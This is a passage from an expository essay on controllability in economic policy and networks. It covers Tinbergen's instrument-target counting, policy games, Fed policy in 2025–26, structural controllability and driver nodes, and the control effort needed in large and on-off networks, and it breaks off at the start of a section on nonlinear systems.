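In the second row, the bank has one target and one free instrument, and it gets exactly the gap it wants, which is zero. The government spends 2 without changing the gap. If the government wanted a gap of 3 instead of 2, it would spend 3, the bank would set the rate at 6, and the gap would still be zero. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues call such a policy ineffective, meaning that a change in the player's objectives never changes the equilibrium value of the target.

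In the last row, the bank and the government both have enough instruments. The bank responds to spending f by setting the rate to 2f, and the government responds to rate r by setting spending to 2 + 0.5r. Starting from a neutral rate, spending goes to 2, the rate to 4, spending to 4, the rate to 8, and so on without end. If the two agreed on a target gap, the conflict would vanish, but they would still have to choose among the many combinations of r and f that produce that gap.

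Di Bartolomeo and colleagues prove both results for any number of players and targets in linear models. If one player has as many independent instruments as targets, the others lose all influence over the targets they share with it. If two such players share a target and want different values for it, no equilibrium exists. An analyst can check these conditions by counting instruments and targets, without solving the game. Acocella and colleagues use this approach to explain many earlier findings that monetary policy had no effect on output. Di Bartolomeo, Acocella and Hughes Hallett (2005), in *Dynamic Controllability with Overlapping targets*, had already extended the idea to games played over time. They found that small changes in how people form expectations can make an equilibrium appear or disappear in a widely used model of monetary policy.

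The 2008 paper counts instruments and targets in a model where a central bank sets the interest rate and a government sets fiscal policy. If the bank cares only about inflation, it reaches its inflation target, and the government can still affect output. If, in addition, the government cares only about output, both reach their targets, which is roughly the division of labour intended for the euro area. If both care only about inflation and disagree on what it should be, there is no equilibrium. The paper gives the United States in the 1970s and Europe in the 1980s as examples.

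Those examples are hard to take literally. Both economies had some rate of inflation throughout, and their interest rates and deficits did not escalate without limit. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues point out that an equilibrium exists once using an instrument carries a penalty, and every real instrument carries a penalty or has a limit. The theorem may be most useful as a warning that two strong agencies with conflicting targets will push their instruments to extremes before either gives way.

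### Expectations and control

The public can also react to policy. In *The Inconsistency of Optimal Plans* (1977), Kydland and Prescott argued that control theory cannot apply to economic planning when expectations are rational, because planning is then a game against people who anticipate the plan. Expectations are rational when people forecast as well as the available information and the true model allow.

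Di Bartolomeo and colleagues answer with a model in which this period's targets depend on their values last period, the values people expect next period, and the current instruments. Suppose half of next period's expected inflation feeds into inflation today, and the government aims for 2 percent in every period. If people expect it to succeed, their expectations contribute 1 percentage point, and the instruments must supply the rest. Because the expected values equal the targets, they are known numbers, like those in d, and the remaining equations have a solution exactly when M has enough independent columns. The counting rule is therefore the same as without rational expectations. A government that can hit every target also has no reason to depart from its plan later, so its plan is credible.

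The argument takes the coefficients as fixed and requires enough instruments. The temptation to abandon a plan, which worried Kydland and Prescott, arises when the policymaker has to compromise between goals. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because rational expectations do not take control away from a policymaker who has it, but can do considerable damage when there are too few instruments. The 2008 paper held that the equations for all periods can always be combined and solved. *A general theory of controllability and expectations anchoring for small-open economies* (Hughes Hallett, Di Bartolomeo and Acocella, 2011) excludes the case in which the product of the matrices for past and expected values has an eigenvalue of 1.

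More surprisingly, they claim that expectations can add to control. A rate that the bank announces for the next period may affect the economy in this one, and if its effects differ from those of today's rate, the announcement counts as another instrument. Suppose a one-point rise today lowers output by 1 and inflation by 0.5, while announcing a one-point rise for the next period, if people believe it, lowers both by 1 today. A bank that cuts its rate by two points and announces a two-point rise lowers inflation by 1 at once and leaves output unchanged. Without anticipation, a single instrument would need at least two periods to reach two targets.

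But when next period comes, the bank may not want the two-point rise. Hughes Hallett and colleagues accept that policymakers may never carry out what they announce, but say this does not matter as long as people expect it now. This seems to dismiss the problem too easily, because people who know the bank's goals can ask whether it will still want the higher rate next period. If they conclude that it won't, the announcement has no effect, so the extra instrument depends on the bank's reputation for doing what it announces.

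### Inflation and output in the long run

Yuan and Miller (2013), in *Target Controllability and Time Consistency*, study a central bank with one instrument and targets for both inflation and output. Their model is a Phillips curve that looks both backward and forward:

π(t) = φπ(t−1) + (1−φ)βπᵉ(t+1) + κx(t) + shock

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is expected inflation, x is the gap between output and its natural level, φ is the weight on past inflation, β is a discount factor slightly below 1, and κ is the effect of the output gap on inflation. In the long run, without shocks, inflation is the same in every period, and the equation reduces to

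(1−φ)(1−β)π = κx.

Yuan and Miller prove that the bank can reach both targets in the long run if and only if the targets satisfy this steady-state Phillips curve. The condition is the same whether the bank commits to a plan or decides anew each period.

The condition is strict. With illustrative values of φ = 0.5, β = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, an inflation target of 2 percent per period is compatible only with an output gap of 0.1 percent. A government that wanted output permanently 1 percent above its natural level would have to accept inflation of 20 percent per period. The toy economy has a condition of the same type, p = 2g, but with a very different slope, so the exact trade-off depends on the model. In both cases, the sustainable pairs form only a line because there is one instrument.

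In Yuan and Miller's model, the constant part of inflation's excess over its target arises because the central bank has one instrument for two incompatible targets. It disappears once the government gives the bank a more modest output target. Economists usually blame a lasting excess on the bank's temptation to break its promises, but Yuan and Miller think this confuses two problems. In their model, broken promises still matter for how the bank responds to shocks. Their targets are long-run values, and they cite work by Aoki and by Buiter and Gersovitz on the harder requirement that targets follow a chosen path.

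### One interest rate at the Federal Reserve

US law gives the Federal Reserve two goals, maximum employment and stable prices. When demand collapses, both employment and inflation fall and a lower interest rate helps with both, so a shortage of instruments can go unnoticed for years. In late 2025, tariffs were raising the prices of goods while hiring weakened. Inflation was 2.8 percent, against a goal of 2, and unemployment had risen to 4.4 percent. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Powell's Press Conference* (2025), Jerome Powell, then the chair, described the shortage of instruments: "You've got one tool. You can't do two things at once." According to the transcript, nine of the twelve voting members supported a quarter-point cut that December.

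The Fed also began buying short-term government securities that month, starting at $40 billion a month. Powell said the purchases served to keep the market interest rate inside the Fed's chosen range and had no bearing on the stance of policy. They were therefore not a second instrument in Tinbergen's sense.

By September 2026 the balance had shifted. With inflation at about 3.6 percent and unemployment at about 4.1 percent, the Fed raised its rate to between 3.75 and 4 percent. Kevin Warsh, Powell's successor, said that the "predominant focus" was now on prices (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). Harker (2026) argued in *The Fed Chair Picked a Side. The Committee Should Write It Down* that the Fed had chosen to put price stability first when its goals conflict and should say so in writing, which in Theil's terms would mean publishing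 the weights.

In August, Warsh said that the two goals do not conflict, because high inflation itself does great harm, according to Fox Business' *Warsh says Fed's main focus should be on prices*. Over a long enough period, his view is compatible with Yuan and Miller's condition, which allows 2 percent inflation with output very close to its natural level. It is less helpful over the year or two in which higher interest rates bring inflation down, because they do so partly by reducing demand for workers.

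Financial stability would be a third goal. Interest rates affect borrowing whether or not the Fed has a target for it. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) from October 28, when the Fed left the rate unchanged, notes that credit had tightened for some businesses and households since September. If the Fed wanted specific values for lending, inflation and employment, it could add bank capital requirements as an instrument. As long as their effects were not proportional to those of the interest rate, the Fed would have two independent instruments for three targets.

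## Reaching, holding and inferring only the outcomes that matter

A central bank with targets for lending, inflation and employment has no preferred value for most of the other variables in its model. Warehouse stocks, unfilled orders and last quarter's interest rate are state variables because they carry the effects of past events forward, but few voters have an opinion about them. Full controllability means power over all the state variables at once, which is more than the public normally asks for and, in a large model, more than a policymaker is likely to have. The hiring scheme for a workforce of constant size failed the test for full controllability only because it could not change that size, but its purpose was to change employment.

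### Steering the targets alone

Write the outcomes that people care about as z = Fx, with one row of F for each target. In the toy economy, the row (0, 1) picks out inflation and (1, 0) picks out the output gap. From rest, the inputs can bring the state to any mixture of the columns of K, so they can bring the targets to any mixture of the columns of FK. The system is output controllable if those mixtures include every value of z, which is the case exactly when

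rank(FK) = rank(F).

"Output" here is an engineering term for what a machine delivers, not production. According to *Duality between controllability and observability for target control and estimation in networks* (Montanari, Duan and Motter, 2025), the name comes from applications in which the targets were also the measurements, but the condition applies to any F.

For the hiring scheme, with employment as the only target, FK is (1, 0.65). Its rank is 1, so in the model the scheme can bring employment to any value. A system whose K has rank n passes this rank test for every choice of F, but a system whose K has lower rank can still pass for some targets.

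The two identical regions under one central bank are such a case. If the first region's output gap is the only target, FK is the first row of K, (−0.5, −0.4), and the test succeeds. It also succeeds if the second region's gap is the only target. With both gaps as targets, F has rank 2 but FK still has rank 1, so the bank cannot choose the two gaps separately. A government that tests its targets one at a time can therefore commit to a set of targets it cannot achieve together.

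### Reaching, holding and following

The rank condition covers only the ability to reach the target values at one moment. In 1965 the control theorists Roger Brockett and Mihajlo Mesarović distinguished this from stronger demands. They used the term "reproducibility" for what economists call "controllability", as Yuan and Miller explain. Point control brings the targets to chosen values at a given date. Path control makes them follow a prescribed course over an interval, and implies point control. Asymptotic control only requires that the targets eventually settle at the chosen values, and is the closest of the three to holding a target.

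The toy economy can reach any pair of values for inflation (p) and the output gap (g), but it can stay only where p = 2g. If the bank cares about inflation alone, it can hold inflation at any level by accepting an output gap half as large. Inflation of 2, for example, goes with an output gap of 1 and an interest rate 0.4 points below neutral.

The bank can also return to a point repeatedly without holding it. From (1, 1), which is not a resting point, it can set the rate at +1.5 and then at −1.92. The output gap falls to 0.05 while inflation rises to 1.1, and a period later both are back at exactly 1. The bank can repeat this cycle forever. Over the full cycle the output gap averages 0.525 and inflation 1.05, so average inflation is still twice the average gap, although both would look steady to anyone who saw only every second figure.

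Following a path for inflation takes a different rule in each period:

r = 3.4g + 8.1p − 10p*

where p* is the inflation rate that the bank wants two periods later. With p* = 0 this is the dead-beat rule. The table shows the bank lowering inflation from 2 to 0, in equal steps from period 1 onwards.

| Period | Inflation p | Output gap g | Interest rate r set in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | +4.2 |
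| 1 | 1.8 | −2.1 | +1.44 |
| 2 | 1.2 | −2.4 | +1.56 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −2.7 | −4.32 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bank cannot affect inflation in period 1, because the rate takes two periods to act on it. Schumacher, in *System-Theoretic Trends in Econometrics*, calls such a delay the "adjustment time" or "policy lead", and the definition of path control for discrete-time models allows for it. Once the bank has chosen a path for inflation, it cannot also choose output, and each equal reduction in inflation requires a deeper slump than the one before.

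Variables left out of F can behave much worse than this. Suppose a bank must keep the output gap equal to inflation, so its single target is z = g − p, with a desired value of zero. The system passes the rank test, and from (1, 1) the bank can comply in every period by setting r = −0.6g. But when g equals p, next period's inflation is 0.2p + 0.9p = 1.1p, so inflation and the output gap both grow by 10% each period without limit, even though the bank meets its target exactly.

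### Path control and Tinbergen's count

Schumacher states the condition for path control in terms of transfer functions, the formulas that link an input directly to an outcome. If s stands for a step of one period forward, the interest rate's transfer function is

−0.5/(s − 0.8) for the output gap

−0.1/[(s − 0.8)(s − 0.9)] for inflation.

The analyst puts these in a table with a row for each target and a column for each instrument. Path control is possible if and only if the rows are independent for at least one value of s. With one instrument the table has a single column, so at most one target can be made to follow a chosen path. Controlling the paths of several targets therefore requires at least as many instruments as targets, a requirement that dynamic analysis had seemed to relax.

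At s = 1 the two formulas give −2.5 and −5, the permanent effects of a one-point rise in the rate. Tinbergen's matrix M is thus the transfer table at s = 1, and any set of targets that passes his test also passes the test for path control. However, a set can pass the test for path control and fail his. For example, a subsidy for new cars may only bring purchases forward, so that each extra sale this period means one fewer in the next. A constant subsidy then has no lasting effect on sales, so M is zero, but a government can still keep sales above normal by raising the subsidy every period for as long as it can afford to.

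Preston and Masanao Aoki brought dynamic target control into economics. Aoki's 1975 article generalized Tinbergen's condition to a rank condition for following target paths in dynamic models. Wohltmann (1984), in *A Note on Aoki's Conditions for Path Controllability*, showed that in continuous time this condition is necessary but not sufficient, unless the policymaker can use impulses (instantaneous inputs of unlimited size).

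Whether a government has path control depends partly on which paths it insists on, as the Phillips model with a spending lag shows. In that model, output follows dY/dt = −0.5Y + 2G, and actual spending G adjusts gradually to the spending that policymakers order. If the chosen path for output suddenly steepens by 1 per year, G has to jump by 0.5 at that moment. This requires an impulse, because no finite spending order can make G jump. Finite orders are enough for a smooth path that starts from the economy's actual condition.

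In *Macroeconomic Policy in a Dynamic Two Country Model*, Aoki and Canzoneri (1977) argued that the home government could use two instruments, the money supply and public spending, to steer output, the price level and the exchange rate along any paths. In their model, two countries produce the same good and trade bonds that investors regard as equivalent. They attributed the third degree of freedom to investment, which changes the capital stock over time. Wohltmann's results contradict their claim, because path control in continuous time always needs at least as many instruments as targets. The rank test that Aoki and Canzoneri used does establish point control, so the government could bring all three variables to chosen values at one date.

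Aoki and Canzoneri's warnings about the result also apply to point control. A controllability test shows that a suitable policy exists, but to calculate it the home government would have to know the future course of everything outside its control, including the foreign government's policy. The model is also symmetric, so the foreign government has the same power over the same exchange rate. If the two governments want different values, at least one will fail. They concluded that their world economy was "too controllable or too intertwined" for governments to set policy independently.

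### Is a target worth reaching if nobody can hold it?

Buiter and Gersovitz (1981), in *Issues in Controllability and the Theory of Economic Policy*, defended the dynamic concepts with four propositions:

- Dynamic controllability is central to stabilization policy.
- Reaching a target state may be of economic interest even if policy cannot maintain it.
- Dynamic controllability matters especially for "historical" models, roughly those in which past events determine where the economy stands today.
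- The conditions for any kind of dynamic controllability differ from Tinbergen's static condition and are weaker.

The second proposition is the most contentious, since reaching full employment and price stability for one quarter does not solve much. But some goals need to be met only at a particular time. A health service may need spare beds for a winter epidemic, and a country may have to satisfy an entry test for a currency union. A state that policymakers cannot hold can also be a useful step towards one they can. For example, the dead-beat rule brings the toy economy from (1, 1) to rest by way of an output gap of −4.95 with inflation at 1.1. No constant rate could keep the economy there, but this is the only route to zero in two periods. The defence is weakest for outcomes that are valuable because they last, and employment is probably one of those.

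Wohltmann's note qualifies the fourth proposition. When the targets are the state variables themselves, path control and Tinbergen's static condition are equivalent, so the dynamic requirement is no weaker than the static one.

### Inferring the targets from the data

A public that cares about a few outcomes may also be content to know only those. A system is functionally observable if the inputs and a finite record of measurements determine z, even if they leave the rest of the state uncertain. The condition is

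rank of O stacked on F = rank(O).

Adding the rows of F to the observability matrix O must not increase its rank, which means every row of F must be a linear combination of the rows of O. The same combination of the measurements then gives the target. If any row is not such a combination, some change in the state affects the target without changing any measurement.

With output-gap data alone, both rows of the toy economy's O lie in the direction (1, 0). Adding the row (0, 1) for inflation raises the rank from 1 to 2, so inflation fails the test. The output gap passes trivially, because adding its row, (1, 0), leaves the rank at 1. Any combination that includes inflation also fails, such as the distance p − 2g from the line of resting points. So the statistical office could not tell from these data whether the economy was in a condition the bank could sustain.

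The two regions show that functional observability and output controllability do not mirror each other the way observability and controllability do under Kalman's principle of duality. The table compares what a common interest rate can steer with what can be inferred from the published average of the two output gaps. The regions have identical dynamics, so the second problem is the dual of the first.

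| Target | Can the common rate steer it? | Does the average reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two gaps | Yes | Yes |
| First region's gap | Yes | No |
| Difference between the gaps | No | No |
| Both gaps | No | No |

In the second row, steering and inferring are no longer symmetric. A bank steering the first region can ignore what happens to the second, but a forecaster inferring the first region's gap must account for the second's, because the only published figure is the average of the two. An average of 1 is consistent with gaps of 1 and 1 or of 5 and −3.

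Montanari and colleagues proved that functional observability of a system always implies output controllability of its dual, a result they call weak duality. For targets that pass the output controllability test, the converse holds only if the directions that the data reveal stay perpendicular to those that the data hide after F maps the state to targets. For the regions, the data reveal (1, 1) and hide (1, −1), which are perpendicular, but the row (1, 0) maps both to 1, so the condition fails. If F covers the whole state, the condition always holds, and Kalman's duality follows as a special case.

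They also give an example in which an observer measures one of five variables. Three others directly affect it. Two of these are constant, and the third is the target. As long as the target responds to its own current level, the observer can distinguish its influence in the data. Without that response, the observer can recover only the sum of the three, not the target itself, although the dual system remains output controllable. An algorithm that chooses good places for inputs may therefore choose bad places for measurements.

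### Targets in networks

Network scientists took up the control of selected variables after Jianxi Gao and colleagues published a study of "target control" in 2014. They showed that in a network that branches like a tree, a single driver node (a variable with its own independent input) can control a set of targets if each is at a different distance from it. For example, a ministry's head office might pass instructions to two regional offices, one of which passes them on to a local branch. By sending different instructions in succession, the minister can have the head office, one regional office and its branch acting on three different instructions at once. But the two regional offices always receive the same instruction at the same time, so the minister cannot steer them separately.

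The rule applies only to variables that do not influence their own future values, which excludes most opinions and habits. Montanari, Duan and Motter (2023), in *Target Controllability and Target Observability of Structured Network Systems*, derived conditions for a wider class of networks, including ones with loops. They also found that if every target influences its own next value, the asymmetry between steering and inferring disappears for almost all strengths of influence. The two regions are an exception only because their coefficients are exactly equal. If the second region kept 0.7 of its gap each period instead of 0.8, then without policy changes the first region's gap could be calculated from two successive averages, y(0) and y(1), as 20y(1) − 14y(0). This estimate would be fragile, since an error of 0.1 in y(1) would shift it by two points.

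Estimating only the targets can save a good deal of measurement and computation. *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (Montanari, Duan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with ten variables, two of which are measured directly. Estimating the whole state requires reconstructing the other eight, while estimating a single target requires tracking only two quantities. If one of the two sensors is removed, the target is still observable, but estimating it requires tracking seven quantities. The paper also applies the method to epidemics, using data from places with enough testing to infer the share of people infected in places with little.

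Yes-or-no tests do not show how to divide a limited effort among the available inputs. *Controllability Allocation Scores for Targeted Network Intervention* (Sato, 2025) supplements them with graded measures of control effort. Each candidate input receives a share of a fixed total, and the best shares either maximize the range of targets reachable with a given effort or minimize the average effort of reaching a target. The target controllability score is the version in which the inputs act directly on the target variables, so each share measures how important it is to intervene at its variable.

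The choice of targets can change the best division of the total between instruments. Suppose the toy economy has one instrument that acts directly on output and another, equally strong, that acts directly on inflation. If the goal is to control both variables within a single period, each instrument should get half the total under either criterion. If only inflation matters, the inflation instrument should get all of it, because the output instrument doesn't affect inflation until a period later.

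Sato used brain networks from 88 people to test a shortcut that calculates the scores from a model containing only the targets and the links between them. The shortcut was accurate over short horizons, but over longer ones its accuracy differed markedly between the two criteria. The error depends on how strongly the targets interact with the variables left out, so an analyst may need to include a variable in the model even without any interest in its value.

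## Testing controllability when only the network of influences is known

All the tests so far need numbers for A and B, which are hard to get for a large social system. A researcher may know which banks lend to each other, or who takes advice from whom in a company, without knowing how strongly a change in one affects another. In 1974 the control theorist C.-T. Lin asked what one can conclude from the pattern of influences alone. Lin treated each coefficient as either fixed at zero, where there is no direct influence, or free to take any value. A system is structurally controllable if some choice of values for the free coefficients makes it controllable, and in that case almost every choice does.

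### Lin's two conditions

Draw an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences, and from each input to the variables it acts on. For a single input, as Pickard, Mao and Chen (2026) explain in *Structural Controllability of Large-Scale Hypergraphs*, the system is structurally controllable exactly when two conditions hold:

- A path of arrows leads from the input to every variable.
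- Every group of variables has at least as many direct sources of influence as it has members. The input counts as a source, and so do members that influence each other or themselves.

A price subsidy in the toy economy breaks the first condition, because no path leads from inflation to output. The second condition fails when there are more "subordinates" than "superiors", in Liu and Barabási's words.

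Suppose the government sets pay at a public hospital, and three private clinics base next year's pay entirely on the hospital's pay this year. The clinics are a group of three with one source. With the hospital listed first, B is (1, 0, 0, 0) and AB is (0, a, b, c), where a, b and c are the strengths of the three influences. A²B is zero, so K has rank 2 whatever the strengths are. The government can move the clinics' pay only in the proportions a : b : c.

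### Counting driver nodes

Lin's conditions apply to inputs the analyst has already chosen. Finding the smallest set of inputs that satisfies them by trial and error would mean testing almost 2^N sets for N variables. In 2011 Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási replaced this search with the well-studied problem of maximum matching. The task is to mark as many arrows between variables as possible, so that no two marked arrows start at the same variable and no two end at the same variable. Similar limits apply to filling vacancies when each applicant can take only one job and each job can go to only one applicant.

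A marked arrow gives the variable at its end a source that it need not share. Each variable without a marked incoming arrow is a driver node and needs an independent input. The smallest number of driver nodes is therefore

N − (number of marked arrows), or 1 if every variable has a marked incoming arrow.

Fast algorithms for matching already existed, so the method works on networks with hundreds of thousands of variables.

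In the hospital example, all three arrows start at the hospital, so only one can be marked. That leaves 4 − 1 = 3 driver nodes, which are the hospital and any two clinics.

Liu, Slotine and Barabási found that the number of driver nodes, the variables that must be driven directly, depends mainly on how many links each variable has. Sparse networks with a few large hubs need the most driver nodes. In random networks, the share of variables that must be driven falls roughly exponentially as the average number of links per variable rises. Most of the real networks they studied had few or no links whose loss would increase the number of driver nodes.

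*Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics* (Gates and Rocha, 2015) reports that researchers have used the method to argue that biological systems are harder to control than social or technological ones, and to identify key banks in interbank lending. Liu and Barabási describe a 2014 analysis of why networks need driver nodes. The main reason in social networks was people with no incoming influence, who always need a direct input, while in trust hierarchies it was a surplus of people at the ends of chains. The finding about social networks may partly reflect how researchers collect the data, because a person becomes a driver node if a survey fails to record whom they listen to.

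### One input or three?

The clinics in the example set pay without regard to what they paid the year before, which is unrealistic because most employers start from last year's pay. Suppose instead that each year they close 10, 40 and 70 percent of the gap between their pay and the hospital's. They then carry over 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 of their own deviation from normal pay, while the government resets hospital pay every year. Each clinic now has an arrow from itself to itself, and all three arrows can be marked. The count drops to 1, and an input at the hospital is enough.

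| How pay carries over from year to year | Driver nodes needed |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 3 |
| At the same rate in all four places | 3 |
| At 0.9 in two clinics, not at all in the third clinic and the hospital | 2 |
| At a different rate in each place | 1 |

The second row follows because adding the same number to every variable's effect on itself leaves the rank of K unchanged, an identity that Liu and Barabási give. Counting arrows can't show this, because matching treats the four rates as unrelated numbers.

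Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2012) criticize the 2011 model for this sensitivity in *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks*. The model ran in continuous time, where a variable without an arrow to itself keeps its value unless something else changes it. The network data rarely included such arrows, so the model in effect gave nearly all variables the same decay rate, zero. Cowan and colleagues accept the mathematics but reject this assumption, because natural populations die off and molecules decay at different rates. They also point out that a continuous-time network without such arrows can never settle down by itself. Its eigenvalues sum to zero, so if some modes die out, others must grow.

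Once each variable has its own rate, one input is enough to control almost any linear network. In the simplest proof by Cowan and colleagues, a single input acts on every variable, and the variables have no links to each other. This system is controllable if no two rates are equal. By this reasoning, a single national pay announcement could bring a thousand unconnected clinics to a thousand different pay levels. They consider such a conclusion "neither reasonable nor practical" and take it as a reason not to use structural controllability in this way. They add that one input can't hold a thousand variables at chosen values, much as in Tinbergen's rule.

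Wages, prices, habits and opinions persist at different rates, so Cowan and colleagues describe society better on this point. But their count of 1 can be badly misleading. To raise pay by 1 percent in the slowest clinic and leave the other two unchanged, the government would have to set hospital pay 56 percent above normal in one year, 50 percent below in the next and 10 percent above in the third. If the clinics carried over 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88 of their pay deviations, the first setting would have to be about 50,000 percent above normal. For clinics this similar, 3 is the more useful answer even though it is formally wrong. It is also more useful when policy has to work much faster than the variables fade by themselves, and Cowan and colleagues accept the 2011 assumption as reasonable in that case.

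The count also depends on what the variables are. Nepusz and Vicsek, in *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011), put the variables on the links instead of the nodes, so a person can send different messages to different contacts. The driver nodes are then mainly those with more outgoing than incoming links, whereas in the earlier model inputs tended to reach hubs only indirectly. If the hospital negotiated separately with each clinic, it would be the only driver node but would send three independent signals.

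### Why passing the test is weak evidence

The two identical regions under one central bank failed the rank test, but they passed when one region's persistence changed from 0.8 to 0.7. A change to 0.7999 would have been enough. In the 1960s, E. B. Lee and Lawrence Markus proved more generally that arbitrarily small changes to the coefficients can make any uncontrollable linear system controllable, and that a controllable system stays controllable if the changes are small enough.

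The reason is easiest to see in the determinant of K, which is zero exactly when the columns are not independent. For the two regions, it is a quarter of the difference between their rates of persistence. In any system with one input, the determinant is a polynomial in the coefficients. Unless that polynomial is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set of values so thin that coefficients drawn at random would miss it with probability 1.

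Estimated coefficients always contain some error, so an economist who estimates 0.80 for one region and 0.81 for the other will find the system controllable even if the true rates are equal. One would also expect an arbitrary model to be controllable. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations from 2014 on random networks of up to 100 variables, in which acting on a single variable was enough for controllability in over 99 percent of cases. By duality, observability is just as common, so finding that a statistic formally reveals the whole state of a large model is not very informative either.

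### When failure is real

Some failures of controllability are systematic, so better data would not remove them. They arise because some coefficients are exactly zero or exactly related, and no realistic change breaks the relation.

Missing links are the simplest case. If a country's instruments have no effect on the world oil price, more precise estimates of the other coefficients will not make the price controllable.

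Conserved totals can also mislead a test based only on the pattern of influences. In the scheme for a workforce of constant size, each hire adds one person to the employed and removes one from the jobless. Lin's method treats the +1 and the −1 as unrelated numbers, so it would wrongly pass the scheme as controllable. The model would be controllable if each hire removed only 0.99 of a person from the jobless, but the workforce would then grow by one person for every hundred hired. Analysts who use only the pattern of influences therefore need to check for conserved totals separately.

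Symmetry can also make a system exactly uncontrollable. Suppose that two clinics follow the hospital and also watch each other, and that pay does not otherwise persist from one period to the next. If the hospital affects them with strengths a and b, the first affects the second with strength c, and the second affects the first with strength d, the system is uncontrollable exactly when a²c = b²d. Unrelated clinics would satisfy this equation only by coincidence. But if both use the same formula, then a = b and c = d, and no hospital pay policy can influence the difference between their pay. Many opinion models have this kind of symmetry among followers.

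Ballotta and colleagues discuss networks in which every variable moves towards its neighbours. Two variables with the same neighbours are called twins, and an input that acts equally on both, or on neither, cannot change the difference between them. Because of twins, almost half the variables in a network may need direct inputs, even if no two of its modes share an eigenvalue.

### A guarantee for every strength

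A stricter test is whether the system is controllable for every nonzero strength of influence, not just for almost all. Control theorists call this strong structural controllability. Ballotta and colleagues describe a colouring rule that decides it when each input acts on one variable and the variables' effects on themselves can take any value. Variables with inputs start black and the rest start white. Whenever a black variable has an arrow to exactly one white variable, that variable turns black too. The system is strongly structurally controllable exactly when every variable ends up black.

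If only the hospital has an input, the colouring stops at once because the hospital points to three white clinics. If two of the clinics also have inputs, the third turns black. Three inputs are therefore enough for all strengths and rates of persistence, while one is enough for almost all of them. An analyst who knows only the arrows can report both numbers, which is more honest than reporting either alone.

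Checking a given set of inputs this way is easy, but finding the smallest set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large networks. Ballotta and colleagues note that most results apply to networks that do not change over time, and that existing tests can be too strict or incomplete when coefficients depend on each other or have known signs. Adding links can make a network more robust to failures but remove the guarantee that it is controllable.

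For systems whose coefficients are known, they also report a surprising result: choosing the fewest variables to act on is much harder computationally when the aim is to reach one particular state than when it is to make the whole system controllable. A simple step-by-step method comes reasonably close to the smallest number needed to make the whole system controllable. Under standard assumptions, though, no fast method for reaching a particular state can guarantee to do much better than acting on every variable.

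### Large networks that pass in theory and fail in practice

None of these tests limits the size of the inputs. Sun and Motter (2013), in *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, examined how much this matters in random networks, many with 100 variables. Each variable had its own rate of persistence, so one driver node was enough in theory. They calculated the least-effort input for reaching a target and counted a success if the computed end state was within a millionth of the target. The calculation almost always failed when fewer than about a fifth of the variables were driver nodes, and almost always succeeded slightly above that share. The switch was sharper in larger networks.

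The problem was in the controllability Gramian, a matrix that adds up the effects of inputs over time and shows how much effort it takes to move the system in each direction. The rank of K did not reveal it. That rank can be unreliable to compute for large systems, but here it was computed reliably and was full. In a simple chain of variables, K can be as well conditioned as a matrix can be while the Gramian is almost impossible to invert. Higher numerical precision hardly helps, because the Gramian's conditioning worsens exponentially as driver nodes are removed.

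Sun and Motter also found that reaching a nearby target can require a long detour. When 15 percent of the variables were driver nodes, the path to a target 0.01 away had an average length of about 100,000. The toy economy has a small version of this problem. At an output gap of 1 and inflation of 1, inflation is rising. To bring inflation down to 0.99 and end with the same output gap, the bank must first push the gap below half of inflation. It would have to do the same for a reduction of 0.0001.

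The threshold of a fifth can't be assumed to hold for societies, because the networks and their coefficients were random and no government needs to hit a target to within a millionth. The detours are harder to dismiss, because Sun and Motter prove that some detour is needed from almost every starting state if any variable lacks a direct input. Their results also make the dispute over persistence less important. Small changes to the model can raise the theoretical number of driver nodes from one to many, but the number needed in practice changed far less.

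Real networks can also pass the test and still be hard to steer. Ballotta and colleagues describe a 2024 study of human brain networks with 90 regions. After isolated regions were removed, every network was structurally controllable from a single region, but the effort needed varied by orders of magnitude depending on the region chosen. Steering from a well-chosen tenth of the regions took about as little effort as steering from all 90.

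Many researchers have therefore turned from yes-or-no tests to measures of effort, as Motter (2022) notes in *Prevalence and scalable control of localized networks*. Umezu and Sato (2026), in *Infinite-horizon controllability scores for linear time-invariant systems*, extend the controllability scores to problems without a deadline. They find that minimizing average effort can assign zero to an input needed to control a mode that does not die out. Maximizing the range of reachable states avoids this problem.

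### When variables are on or off

Gates and Rocha tested predictions based only on network structure, using networks whose variables are either on or off. One network had three variables, with the first influencing the second and both influencing the third. Both matching and a related method imply that an input at the first variable is enough to control the network. Gates and Rocha tried all 64 possible sets of rules for this network and found that the first variable fully controlled it in only 8. In some sets, at least one of the influences has no effect, but even among the 20 sets in which all three have an effect, the first variable gave full control in only 4.

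Suppose one shop opens on Sundays if the market leader did so the week before, and another opens only if both the leader and the first shop did. Whatever the leader does, the second shop can never be open on a Sunday when the first is closed, because the second opens only if the leader opened the week before, and then the first opens too. In a linear model with the same network of influences, an input at the leader could bring the two shops to any combination of values.

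Full control may be too strict a requirement, so Gates and Rocha also tested whether an input could move a network between the patterns it eventually settles into. They used a loop of three variables, each of which also influences itself, and excluded sets of rules that produce only one such pattern. One driver node failed for 65 percent of the remaining sets and two failed for 36 percent, although matching implies that one is always enough. In models of gene regulation, structure-based predictions of the number of driver nodes needed were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

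These results are consistent with Lin's theorem, which covers only linear systems. But they are a reason not to apply it to choices such as whether to vote, strike or withdraw money from a bank, where one source of influence may have no effect without another. Pickard and colleagues have extended Lin's two conditions to some networks with group interactions, but a map of who influences whom doesn't show which rule people follow.

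## Nonlinear systems: what the linear tests miss

A shop that is either open or closed is an extreme case of nonlinearity. In most nonlinear models of society, the variables change smoothly, but effects are not proportional to their causes. For example, the first thousand leaflets about a vaccine persuade more people than the tenth thousand. A smooth curve is almost straight near any one point, so analysts often linearize a nonlinear model, replacing it with a linear one that is accurate near a chosen point, and run Kalman's tests on the linear model. The results prove less about the original system than people often assume.

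### What a linearization proves

The theory is simplest in continuous time, so a prime now means a rate of change. Take

x' = x − x³ + u

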